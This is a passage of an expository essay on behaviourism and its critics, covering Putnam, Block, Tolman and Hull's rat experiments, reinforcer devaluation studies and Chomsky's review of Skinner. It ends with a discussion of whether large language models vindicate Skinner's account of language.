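1. A translation of "she believes that it is raining" may contain only words for behaviour and circumstances.
2. What she does because of this belief depends on what she wants and on what else she believes.
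3. So a description of her behaviour will fit the belief only if it also mentions her desires and other beliefs.
4. Nobody can translate the desires first, because what a desire leads her to do depends on her beliefs.
5. So there is no such translation.

Someone who believes it is raining will take her umbrella if she wants to stay dry and thinks it works, but will leave it at home if she would enjoy getting soaked. Saying that she would answer "yes" if asked whether it is raining does not help, because she may want to deceive whoever asks. The role of desire was easy to miss in Tolman's definition of a rat's expectation because the experimenters had made sure that the rat wanted food by not feeding it, but controlling when a person eats does not determine everything she wants.

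A behaviourist can try to describe richer dispositions, with a condition for every exception, but this fails because the conditions are themselves about beliefs and desires. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, considers a subtler reply. A glass with a protective coating is still fragile, although it would not break if struck, so perhaps a liar is likewise still disposed to say what she believes. Schlosser grants this but thinks it misses the point, because it treats the link between belief and desire as interference when that link is part of what a belief is.

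He finds a better reply in Ramsey sentences, which David Lewis applied to mental states in 1972. For pain, Schlosser's version comes to this:

S is in pain if and only if there are states x₁, x₂ and x₃ such that

- damage to the body tends to cause x₁,
- x₁ tends to cause wincing and moaning,
- x₁ tends to cause x₂ and x₃, and
- S is in x₁.

x₂ is meant to be the desire to relieve the pain and x₃ a belief about how to do it, but the definition is not circular because it doesn't use the words "desire" or "belief". This is the standard solution for functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use it too, if they take the three states to be the physical bases of dispositions, as the molecular structure of a glass is the basis of its fragility.

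The reply answers the charge of circularity, but it does so by asserting that people have inner states that act on one another. Strict behaviourists wanted to keep such states out of psychology, and Ryle wanted to keep them out of the meaning of mental words. Schlosser thinks his behaviourism still differs from functionalism, because it attributes beliefs to the whole person and denies that any inner state represents anything.

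Schlosser defends behaviourism only up to this point, and then rejects it for two other reasons. Someone can intend to move to another town without yet knowing how, and he sees no particular behaviour that such a person is disposed to perform. This argument does not seem conclusive. The person will probably look at advertisements for flats and hesitate to sign a long lease, and a behaviourist can count a tendency to look for ways to move as a disposition.

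His other reason is silent speech, which is neither a disposition, because it is an event, nor overt behaviour. This is a serious problem for Ryle, but it shows only that something happens inside the speaker. A further argument is needed to show that what happens is a representation.

Schlosser directs the same objections at several recent theories of "embodied" and "enactive" cognition, which try to explain what people do by the body's interaction with its surroundings, without mental representations. Some of their defenders regard a mental image as a re-enactment of seeing. Schlosser asks what the seeing is re-enacted as when there is nothing to see. A behaviour-first view of the mind still has defenders, but its prospects no longer depend on translating sentences about minds into sentences about behaviour.

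### Pain without pain behaviour

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) assumed that full translation had failed. He attacked the weaker claim that sentences about minds imply something about behaviour because of what the words mean, for example that people in pain normally wince or groan.

Putnam began with the example of polio. Once doctors had found the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had not had polio. Putnam argued that this did not change the meaning of the word. Doctors had earlier said "I believe polio is caused by a virus", and most people would say that they were right, which makes sense only if "polio" already meant the disease that normally causes those symptoms. A statement about a cause therefore does not mean the same as a statement about its effects, and Putnam thought this was also true of pain and pain behaviour.

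He then imagined "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves never to wince or scream, and who mention their agonies, if at all, in a pleasant voice. A behaviourist could answer that their children still cry. So Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born with the adults' language and the adults' contempt for showing pain. Finally he imagined the "X-worlders", who do not even admit to having pains. One of them may think that he will scream if this goes on for another minute, and that a scream would disgrace his family, but he pretends not to know the word "pain". The argument is then short:

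1. If "he is in pain" implies something about behaviour because of its meaning, the story of the X-worlders contradicts itself.
2. The story does not contradict itself.
3. So "he is in pain" does not, by its meaning, imply anything about behaviour, even about what people normally do.

The behaviourist can again appeal to richer dispositions and reply that the X-worlder is disposed to scream, since he would do so if he stopped caring about his family's honour. That is true, but caring about honour is a mental state, so the reply is still circular. Ramsey's method can handle the case, because it allows pain to be a state that causes an urge to scream while another state blocks the scream. But this defence, too, relies on inner states.

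Behaviourists could also object that the story is absurd because nobody could test it. Putnam agreed that behaviour alone could not test it, but argued that other evidence might. Suppose that human brains give off waves that a simple code turns into English, and that the decoded text matches what people report thinking. If the X-worlders' waves decoded into complaints about unbearable pain, chance would not be a believable explanation. Scientists similarly infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium. Putnam accepted that later evidence could overturn the conclusion that the X-worlders feel pain, such as a second kind of wave that decoded into jokes about how easily they had fooled us.

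This is a good answer to anyone who accepts only behaviour as evidence. It has less force against Carnap and Hempel, because their tests for mental states included the nervous system from the start. Both men had also moved away from the thesis that Putnam was attacking. By the time Hempel's paper appeared in English in 1949, he thought that dispositions to behave only partly characterise a mental state. Carnap, in a later remark on his own paper, preferred to treat the terms of scientific psychology as theoretical concepts, or "hypothetical constructs". A state that a theory ties only loosely to behaviour can occur without the behaviour, so the X-worlders are no problem for this view, though it gives up the translation thesis.

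### A machine that looks up its answers

Putnam described minds without the usual behaviour, whereas Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a case in which that behaviour occurs with no mind behind it. Block argues against the view that being intelligent is just being disposed to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Alan Turing had proposed a test based on such responses, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine.

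Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the second line. After the judge's next remark, it finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is over. The argument is:

1. If intelligence is a disposition to converse sensibly, then anything with this disposition is intelligent.
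2. The machine has the disposition, for as long as the test lasts.
3. The machine is not intelligent, since it only matches and copies what its programmers worked out.
4. So intelligence is not just a disposition to converse sensibly.

Making the test longer does not help the behaviourist, because the programmers can always write a longer table. A more serious reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge can choose between 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table must cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different sequences, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

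Even if the machine cannot exist, a behaviourist thesis about what "intelligent" means still implies that the machine would be intelligent if it did. A determined behaviourist could accept this implication. Block had no proof that it is false and relied on the judgement, shared by most people, that looking up a line is not thinking.

Behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence, because no such table would fit into the universe. Anything that converses sensibly for an hour must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. But this is an inference from what a system does to how it works inside, so a strict behaviourist cannot use it.

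### What this means for Skinner

Skinner never said that mental words mean the same as words for behaviour, so none of the three arguments refutes him directly. Hempel thought that a report of toothache is shorthand for a list of public tests. Skinner wrote, in a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, that "My tooth aches" is partly under the control of something to which only the speaker can react.

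Moore (2001), in *On Psychological Terms That Appeal to the Mental*, explains how Skinner thought people learn to report their sensations. A child learns to call a pain "sharp" when something sharp strikes it, where adults can see what is happening, and later says "sharp" in response to the sensation alone. Carnap had given a similar example of a tired child who says "Now I am happy to be in bed" because its mother has said "Now you are happy to be in bed" on such occasions. He concluded that the child's sentence, like the mother's, describes its body as others perceive it. Putnam warned against confusing what must be true for people to talk about pain with what must be true for pain to exist. This criticism is fair to Carnap's conclusion but not to Skinner's account, which explains only how people learn to talk about pain.

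Skinner can therefore accept that the X-worlders are in pain. He also answered the problem of silent speech by treating it as covert behaviour, carried out on a smaller scale and, as far as anyone knew, with the same organs as speaking aloud. According to Moore, he was later willing to count activity in the nerves that lead to the muscles as behaviour, even if no muscle moves. This lets silent speech count as behaviour, but makes it harder to say which events in the nervous system a science of behaviour should leave out.

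The circularity objection affects Skinner only indirectly, because he wanted to replace talk of beliefs and desires, not translate it. He would have explained why someone carries an umbrella by what had happened on earlier wet days. It is a factual question whether psychologists can find the relevant parts of a person's history without first asking what the person wants and believes. The way beliefs and desires depend on each other makes this harder, but does not show that it is impossible.

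Block's machine is more awkward for Skinner. He could distinguish it from a person by its history, since the person learned to talk and the machine's answers were built in. But suppose an observer doesn't know either history, and both have given her equally good answers for an hour. In the next minute the machine will run out of answers and the person will go on talking, but she has no reason to expect this difference. She could predict it if she looked inside the machine and found its table of answers.

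## Learning experiments and what stimulus–response theory could explain

Whether psychologists can predict an animal's behaviour from its history alone depends partly on what the animal learns from that history. Edward Thorndike, and later Clark Hull, held that when food follows a response, it strengthens a bond between that response and the stimuli that were present when the animal made it. Hull added that food does this by reducing a drive such as hunger. On this stimulus–response (S–R) theory, the food is not part of the bond, so a rat that finds food on the left side of a maze learns to turn left at the junction without learning that food is there.

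S–R theory is more specific than strict behaviourism, so it is easier to test.

### Learning without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11, according to Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that by day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food all along. The rats that never found food improved only a little over 17 days, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*.

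If each meal strengthens the correct turns a little, one meal should have produced only a small improvement. The sudden drop in errors suggests that the rats had learned much about the maze during the ten days without a food reward, but did not use what they had learned until there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning.

An S–R theorist can point out that the unfed rats improved slightly, so something other than food may have rewarded them. Perhaps they liked getting out of dead ends, or going back to their cages after each run. The bonds could then have existed by day 10 without showing in the rats' behaviour. This reply is fair, but it means that a theorist can't read the strength of a bond directly from performance. Something else must have changed between day 11 and day 12. Drive did not change, because the rats were hungry throughout. The only new thing was the food,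 and a rat at the first junction on day 12 had not yet reached it that day.

### Hull's anticipatory goal response

Tolman's explanation was that the rat now expected food. Hull wanted to explain the same kind of behaviour using only stimuli and responses. According to Gondra (2009), he found a way in 1930, when he was trying to account for the Gestalt psychologists' idea that goals attract. Hull (1934), in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, described a mechanism that works roughly like this:

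1. Eating consists of several responses, such as chewing, swallowing and salivating. A rat cannot eat while it runs, but it can salivate.
2. After a few runs, the sights and smells that come before the meal start to evoke salivation. This happens earlier and earlier on the route, until the entrance evokes it too. Hull called such a detached part of eating a fractional anticipatory goal response, or rG.
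3. The response produces a stimulus inside the rat's body, sG.
4. This stimulus is present whenever the rat makes the turns that lead to food, so it comes to evoke those turns.

In symbols:

entrance → rG → sG → first turn towards the food

The future meal therefore does not have to influence the present turn.

Hull also used the mechanism to explain how a rat might choose a route that has never led it to food in its present surroundings. Suppose a rat knows a short and a long way round an obstacle. Food follows sooner on the short way, so sG evokes the first step of the short way with a strength of 8 units and that of the long way with a strength of 4. In a new room with the same layout, the rat happens to find food a few times by the long way. The new starting point then begins to evoke rG, and with it sG, which adds 4 more units to the short way than to the long way. If those few runs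 have added less than 4 units to the long way, the rat will switch to the short way.

Hull called a set of interchangeable routes like this a habit family. He assumed that rats acquire such families early in life by running about in open space. As a partial test, he suggested raising rats in the dark in hammocks, with their feet on a small treadmill, so that they could exercise without moving from place to place.

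The anticipatory response explains how food found on day 11 could affect the turns on day 12. It is less clear why the effect was so quick, since after one meal only the end of the maze had been directly followed by eating. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), Hull had described a mechanism that could help explain the speed. An animal that repeatedly meets the same series of events reacts to each of them, and each reaction produces internal stimuli that are present when the next event arrives. After some repetitions, the first event alone can set off the whole series of reactions, which may run faster than the events themselves. Hull thought this was how an animal could flee before a danger arrived. A rat with ten days' experience of a maze might likewise go through the rest of the route in miniature while still at the entrance, and so reach rG. But these reactions become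 linked because they occur together, whether or not a reward follows, so an S–R theorist who explains latent learning this way gives up the claim that bonds need reward.

These ideas gave Hull an entirely physical account of expectation. An experimenter can test at least part of it by checking whether the rat salivates before it turns. But Hull also conceded much of what Tolman wanted. The response stands in for food that is not there, guides the rat towards the food's usual place, and occurs even on a day when the experimenter has provided none. Hull wrote that the animal carries about "a kind of replica" of part of the world. Greenwald (1970), in *Sensory Feedback Mechanisms in Performance Control*, later described the mechanism as direction by "anticipatory representation".

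In a footnote to the 1930 paper, Hull allowed that acts which serve only to stimulate other acts might shrink until just "a neural vestige" was left, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, only a brain state would remain, not a covert response. There was also little evidence for covert responses, and in 1934 Hull admitted that psychologists knew little about any of them except salivation. He proposed to judge his assumption that learning transfers within a habit family mainly by whether its consequences agreed with the facts, and said that belief in atoms and electrons rests on the same type of evidence. A cognitive theorist could defend expectations with the same argument.

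Salivation also carries little information. A rat presumably salivates in the same way for a pellet on the left and a pellet on the right, so rG could indicate what is coming but not where. Hull had to explain the rat's direction by habits of movement.

### The sunburst maze

In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used a test of direction to define a rat's expectation. Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed this experiment and the attempts to repeat it in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*. Tolman and his colleagues trained 56 female rats to cross a platform and follow a winding runway to food. A desk lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. On the test day, they removed the food, blocked the runway and added 18 straight paths that fanned out from the platform. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been.

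Of the 56 rats, 53 chose a path, and 19 of those (36%) ran to the end of path 6. The next most popular was path 1, at the edge of the fan, with 9 rats (17%). The experimenters counted only 12 of the paths, so if the rats had chosen at random, four or five would have taken each one. The rats had not run along path 6 before, so they could not have formed a bond between that path and running. Hull could reply that a straight run belongs to the same habit family as a winding one, but he would still have to explain how the rats picked one straight path out of 12.

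The lamp probably doesn't explain which paths the rats chose in 1946, though nobody can rule it out, because Tolman's group never separated it from the food. Tolman and his colleagues argued that the lamp's reflector pointed away from the new paths, and that rats attracted by the light should have chosen the paths next to the favoured one almost as often, but they didn't. Later experimenters moved the lamp, and their rats did not follow it. In one circular version, the food and the lamp were on one side of the platform and the old route left from the other. Most rats chose paths next to the old route, which led them directly away from the food and the lamp. People seem to behave differently. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting* describes a virtual maze in which the light stayed in place for some participants and moved for others, while a third group had only ambient light. According to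 Duvelle and Grieves, many participants headed for the light when it moved.

Others have rarely reproduced the result, which is a much bigger problem. Duvelle and Grieves found 47 experiments in 13 published studies, including the original. The animals or people preferred the shortcut in only 17% of these experiments. In 32% they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. None of the six studies from the twenty years after the original found the effect, although two closely copied its apparatus and training.

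In the 1946 experiment, Tolman's group ignored the six leftmost paths, which were shorter than the rest, and let any rat that took one of them choose again. The rats came from strains bred for good or bad performance in another maze, and had already trained in that maze for 18 days. Duvelle and Grieves do not think any one of these oddities explains the difference from later results. The experiment is too unreliable to support a theory, though it is still a standard example in textbooks.

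The failures are not good evidence for S–R theory either. After the virtual maze task, the researchers asked people to point to where the goal had been. Those who had seldom taken the shortcut pointed as accurately as the group that had taken it most often. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze does not measure spatial knowledge. If so, a rat that takes another path may still know where the food was, and may be exploring a strange apparatus or be frightened of it. Rats often choose a path next to the old one, but they may not be repeating what they did before, because in one study rats with no training had the same preference.

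### Places or turns

Tolman's group also directly compared learning a place with learning a turn, using a maze shaped like a plus sign. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes the comparison and the decade of argument that followed. All the rats started sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. For one group the food was always in the same arm, say the west, so they had to turn right from the north and left from the south. For the other group the food moved so that a right turn always led to it. S–R theorists expected the fixed turn to be easier, but the rats learned the fixed place much faster.

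Blodgett and McCutchan then found the opposite. They always started their rats from the same arm and left the food in one place, so the rats could learn either the place or the turn. The only landmark was a reflecting disc. When the experimenters moved it to the other side of the room, most rats made the same turn as before.

Further experiments supported both sides, and researchers gradually realised that the result depends on the conditions. Rats tend to learn places when there are many objects around the maze, and turns when there are few. After a little training, most of them go to the old place from a new starting point, whereas after a lot of training most repeat the old turn. Stress also makes rats more likely to learn turns. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded in a review that rats are by nature neither place learners nor response learners, and that more experiments to decide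 the matter would be "fruitless". Neuroscientists have since found that place learning depends mainly on the hippocampus, and turn learning mainly on the dorsolateral striatum.

This settlement favours Tolman, because he never had to deny that rats form habits, whereas an S–R theorist who says that rats learn only turns is wrong if they sometimes learn places. The theorist can still say that the rat has learned to approach the window rather than to turn right. Goodman similarly notes that a rat whose only landmark is the disc may just be running towards it. This explanation is less plausible when there are several objects around the maze, though a rat could still approach a familiar view of the room without knowing how the objects are arranged.

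### A food the rat no longer wants

The strongest evidence against simple bonds comes from experiments that did not use a maze. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, giving one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let all the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

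The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing was not due to one group reacting more strongly to its illness.

According to S–R theory, both groups had the same bond between the lever and pressing. The illness had not followed a press, and the rats received no food during the test that could have discouraged them from pressing. Rats in the first group must therefore have learned which food pressing brings and combined this knowledge with what they later learned about the food.

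By 1981 few Hullians were left to answer. Timms (2018), in *In praise of dead behaviourists*, dates the effective end of their school to the death of Hull's ally Kenneth Spence in 1967. They could have answered with the anticipatory goal response. Suppose the lever evokes a slight eating response that is specific to the earned food. Once this food has made the rat ill, the lever evokes something more like gagging, and the rat stops pressing. This predicts the right result only if the response is tied to the lever and not just to the box, where the rats in the second experiment had eaten both foods. The theory would then include a link from pressing to one particular food, which simple S–R theory leaves out.

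Later work complicates the idea that the rat reasons from a belief and a desire. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half the rats were then given an injection straight after a session with sugar, which made them ill. The other half got the same injection six hours after the session, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first action just as much.

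In a further experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sugar, and half of them then tasted it again before the test. These rats performed the first action less than the others did. A person who no longer liked sugar would presumably not perform either action. The rats apparently had to taste the sugar again and find that they disliked it before this affected the first action in the sequence. Robert Rescorla found an effect without a second taste, but Balleine and colleagues suggest that the actions in his apparatus were closer to the food. Hull might have liked these results, because they give the body's reaction to food a role in what the animal does later.

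Adams also discovered that the effect of devaluation can disappear after extended training. The rat then keeps pressing for food that it would refuse to eat, as S–R theory predicts. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) refers to a lengthy series of replications, but other results do not fit a simple rule that more training makes a habit:

- In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats did not respond to devaluation after two or eight training sessions. They did after 16, and the effect was gone again after extended training.
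- In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol were still sensitive to its devaluation after at least 100 sessions, though individual rats varied.
- In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022), ten days of training twice a day did not turn a sequence of actions into a habit.
- de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to induce habits in people and failed each time.

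The amount of training clearly isn't the only thing that matters. The kind of action and how it earns the reward probably matter too. Still, some rats form habits that don't depend on the food's value, and a simple stimulus–response bond may be the right explanation for those habits.

### A map or something less

If a rat learns which food a lever brings, it has some internal state that connects the action with its outcome. That state need not resemble a map, since nothing about it is spatial. The rats in the latent learning experiment may have needed only a record of which part of the maze follows which.

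An animal could take even a real shortcut without a map, by keeping a running total of its own movements. If it goes 3 metres north and then 4 metres east to reach food, it can work out from the total that the food is 5 metres from the start, about 53 degrees east of north. It could then run there directly without having recorded where anything else is. This may be why four blind rats in one sunburst study preferred the shortcut. The explanation fits Tolman's original result less well, because errors add up in such a total. Some of his rats should therefore have chosen the paths on either side of the shortcut, but they took those less often than chance. Duvelle and Grieves still accept that animals have cognitive maps because of other evidence, including recordings from brain cells.

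None of these experiments refutes Skinner, who did not rely on Hull's theory of bonds. He could say that a rat which has earned pellets by pressing, and has since become ill from eating pellets, presses less. The experimenters found this relation between history and behaviour by changing the rats' history. But the pressing and the illness happened at different times, and anyone who wants to predict the result needs a rule for combining them. The hypothesis that the rat has learned which food pressing brings supplies such a rule. It also predicts that the rat will press less if it is fed its fill of pellets instead of being made ill.

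## Language: Chomsky's review of Skinner and the language-model debate

Speech is a harder test for a science of behaviour than running or lever-pressing, because people often say things that nobody has rewarded them for saying and understand sentences they have never heard. In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) tried to explain speech with the principles he had worked out on rats and pigeons. The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed the book two years later, and many people date the decline of behaviourism from his review. Large language models, which learn to write by predicting text, have reopened the argument.

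### Skinner's account of speech

Skinner defined verbal behaviour as behaviour that other people reinforce. A thirsty man can get water by turning on a tap, but saying "water" gets him some only if somebody listens. Skinner classified utterances by what brings them about, so the same word can belong to several classes. "Water" is a mand when a thirsty person asks for it, a tact when somebody says it on seeing a lake, and an echoic response when a child repeats it after a parent. The B. F. Skinner Foundation lists three other elementary classes, which cover reading aloud, responses to other words (such as "Paris" to "capital of France") and the influence of the audience.

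In Skinner's account, children learn a tact, such as saying "chair" in front of a chair, because adults approve when they say it. The approval makes a child more likely to say the word when a chair is present. A new chair evokes the same word because it shares properties with the old ones. Skinner thought psychologists need not add that the child notices a similarity, since the response "simply occurs because of the similarity".

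Skinner explained metaphors in much the same way. A child drinking soda water for the first time said that it tasted "like my foot's asleep". The child had learned the phrase when its foot was tingling and hard to move. Adults had used the lack of movement to judge when the phrase applied, but the child had also come to associate it with the tingling, which soda water produces too. The explanation is ingenious and doesn't involve any comparison in the child's mind, but it is a guess about a past that Skinner had not observed.

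### Chomsky's dilemma

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) accepted the terms "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" in the laboratory, where the experimenter chooses the light, counts the animal's lever presses and delivers the food. He objected to how Skinner applied them to conversation. Chomsky argued that if the terms keep their laboratory meanings, Skinner's statements about speech are false or cover almost none of it. If Skinner uses them more loosely, they become new names for meaning, wanting and believing, and his account is no more scientific than the everyday one.

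Skinner had claimed that someone who says "Dutch" when looking at a painting is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner would then have to say that some other property of the painting controlled the remark. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote. One can always find such a property, so the explanation never fails, but nobody can use it to predict what the person will say.

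A literal reading avoids this emptiness but gets the facts wrong. Skinner described a proper noun as a response under the control of a particular person or thing. But Chomsky had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without having met Eisenhower or seen Moscow. People are also no more likely to say someone's full name when that person is standing in front of them.

Chomsky criticised Skinner's use of "reinforcement" too. In Skinner's book, an artist is reinforced by the effect of his work on other people, a writer by readers who may live centuries later, and someone may be reinforced by "hearing" his own name when nobody has said it. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" meant only that X wants Y, likes it or hopes for it. In Skinner's work with rats, a reinforcer such as a food pellet has to exist and reach the rat. If he meant the word in that sense, he would be wrong about most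 of these cases. Chomsky also remarked that, on Skinner's account of threats, nobody would respond properly to "Your money or your life" without having been killed before, because the account explains the response by past experience of the threatened harm.

### MacCorquodale's reply

Skinner never answered the review. In a later lecture, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, he admitted that he had probably shirked a responsibility and said he was glad Kenneth MacCorquodale had replied for him. MacCorquodale, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* in 1970. He found three main criticisms in the review: that Skinner's account was an untested hypothesis, that its terms only paraphrased everyday ones, and that speech is too complex to be explained by laws as simple as Skinner's.

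MacCorquodale agreed that Skinner's account was a hypothesis but saw nothing wrong with that. Skinner had proposed that laws already established for other behaviour also explain speech, and scientists often extend known laws before they can test the extension. This is a good defence of the project but a weaker one of the book, because Skinner wrote there that the basic processes behind verbal behaviour were "now fairly well understood".

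MacCorquodale also complained that Chomsky had attacked views that Skinner did not hold, and he was largely right about this. Chomsky described at length experiments in which animals learn without satisfying hunger or any similar drive. In one, monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was to look out of a window for 30 seconds. Such results are a problem for Hull's drive-reduction theory, but for Skinner the view only had to make the response more frequent to count as a reinforcer. Chomsky mentioned in passing that Skinner rejected the drive theory, but his readers could easily have missed it.

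MacCorquodale replied to the charge of paraphrase that a painting is only one of the causes of what someone says about it. The remark also depends on who is listening, what they have just asked and the speaker's past experience. A guest whose host has asked where the painting comes from is more likely to say "Dutch" than to mention the wallpaper. The introduction to the 2020 edition of Skinner's book gives a similar example, in which the hints "president", "Virginia", "false teeth" and "cherry tree" together get most Americans to say "George Washington", though each hint alone probably would not.

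This reply partly succeeds. Experimenters could find out what controls the response "Dutch" by showing someone many paintings that differ in light, subject and style, and then predicting the response to a new one. They could also avoid circularity about reinforcement. If praise makes a child draw more, they can predict that it will make the child talk more, and the prediction could fail. So the terms do not have to be empty outside the laboratory. But Skinner ran no such tests for his examples, and named the controlling property only after the speaker had spoken. Chomsky's dilemma is therefore a fair criticism of the explanations in the book, though it does not prove that better ones are impossible.

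On complexity, MacCorquodale replied that a few simple processes can produce very complicated behaviour when they act together. That is true, but he needed to show that Skinner's processes produce grammatical sentences. He also pointed out that genes and reinforcement can both contribute to speech, which Skinner never denied. But if children are built to pick up certain patterns and not others, a theory of how they learn to talk has to describe how they are built, as Chomsky had asked.

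### The grammar inside the speaker

Skinner explained grammar with a class of responses he called autoclitics, which qualify or arrange the speaker's other responses. According to Chomsky's summary, if Sam has rented a leaky boat, the situation first evokes the responses "rent", "boat", "leak" and "Sam", and the speaker then orders them and adds the small words and endings. Speakers also learn frames, such as "X is taller than Y", and can fill them with new words.

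Chomsky objected that a sentence's frame does not determine its structure. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "Marking papers can be a nuisance" have the same frame, yet people say that struggling artists *are* a nuisance and that marking papers *is* one. A behaviourist can reply that these are two frames that look alike, but must then explain what makes them different for the speaker without being able to point to anything in the string of words.

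A related argument is against theories in which each word prompts the next. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) discusses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". If "cabinet" alone prompted the verb, a speaker would probably say "is". To say "are", the speaker has to be influenced by "keys", four words earlier. A memory of four words is enough for this sentence but not for "The keys to the cabinet in the hall are on the table", and for any fixed number of words, some sentence needs more.

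These dependencies can also be nested. In "The keys that the man wants are on the table", "wants" goes with "man" and "are" goes with "keys". English grammar sets no limit to this nesting, and a device with a fixed number of internal states cannot keep track of it at every depth. Real speakers get lost after two or three levels, so the point about unlimited nesting applies more to the grammar than to what people do, while the point about "keys" going with "are" applies to both.

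A grammar deals with these sentences by grouping words. One rule might be that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and that the verb agrees with the main noun of the noun phrase. A second might be that a noun phrase can contain another noun phrase, as "the keys to the cabinet" contains "the cabinet". The verb then agrees with "keys" no matter how many words come in between. A few such rules, applied repeatedly, can generate infinitely many sentences, much as mathematicians derive theorems from axioms.

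Chomsky thought that people recognise a new sentence because it follows from a grammar that each of them has "somehow and in some form internalized", not because it resembles a sentence they already know. Children acquire this grammar quickly and, he thought, in much the same way whatever their intelligence, so he suspected that human beings are specially designed to acquire it. He admitted that nobody knew of a neural structure that could do this, but said the same was true of the simplest kinds of learning.

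Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, credits Chomsky with bringing realism back to psychology. On this view, a rule in the best theory of a speaker is a hypothesis about what is in the speaker's head, with the same standing as a physicist's hypothesis about atoms. But Pylyshyn notes that "the speaker follows rules" can mean several things. It may mean only that the rules describe which sentences the speaker accepts. It may mean that each rule corresponds to something separate inside the speaker, in which case a theory with 30 rules and a theory with 40 describe different speakers even if they allow exactly the same sentences. Or it may mean that the speaker contains a coded version of each rule and uses it. Planets obey the law of gravitation only in the first sense, since they don't use a coded version of it.

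Examples like the keys and the cabinet are strong evidence that something in the speaker tracks which noun the verb belongs to, but much weaker evidence that the speaker contains a coded rule about noun phrases. Psychologists once looked for evidence of such rules by testing the theory that sentences take longer to understand when the grammar needs more steps to derive them. Pylyshyn calls the theory's failure "decisive". The failure showed that linguists cannot simply infer the steps of mental processing from their rules, but it did not refute the idea of an internal grammar.

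### Do language models vindicate Skinner?

To train a language model, engineers give it text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The engineers adjust the numbers inside the model so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After many repetitions on vast amounts of text, the model can write fluently, although nobody programmed a grammar into it.

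The 2025 preprint *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?* argues that these models show that language can be learned from experience and that reinforcement is crucial in learning it. The psychologist Howard Gardner, who cheered when Chomsky attacked Skinner in 1971, has now reopened the question in *Could B.F. Skinner—the archetypical behaviorist psychologist—have been right…or at least half-right?*.

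Chomsky denied two separate claims. The first is that a learner can acquire a language from exposure, without inborn knowledge of grammar. The second is that a learner can use a language it has acquired without any internal structure that represents how sentences are built. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, because a learner may build that structure from what it hears or reads.

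Language models are good evidence for the first claim, at least for a learner with enough text. They learned the grammar of English without the methods that some linguists had considered indispensable, as Piantadosi (2024) argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) object in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that children learn to talk from several orders of magnitude less language. A typical model learns from hundreds of billions of tokens, so its success does not settle whether a child could do the same with what a child hears. It does refute the stronger view that no learner could get grammar from the statistics of text.

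The evidence that reinforcement is crucial is much weaker. Engineers use something like reinforcement in the later training of chatbots, when people rate a model's answers and high ratings make similar answers more likely. But OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, learned only by predicting text. Futrell and Mahowald report that in sentences like the one about the keys, it gave the correct verb form a higher relative probability in all but a few cases. A Skinnerian could say that a correct prediction is its own reinforcement, just as Skinner said that a child who imitates an aeroplane is reinforced automatically when the sound matches. But this reply is open to Chomsky's objection that "reinforcement" then covers anything that helps someone learn.

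A better case for Skinner may lie in how children differ from models. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) accept in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* that models can learn language from text alone, but emphasise that people learn it through interaction. Skinner's speaker also learns from a listener who responds. But a listener can help a child in ways other than reinforcing what it says, such as showing it what a word refers to.

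### Stimulus–response machines

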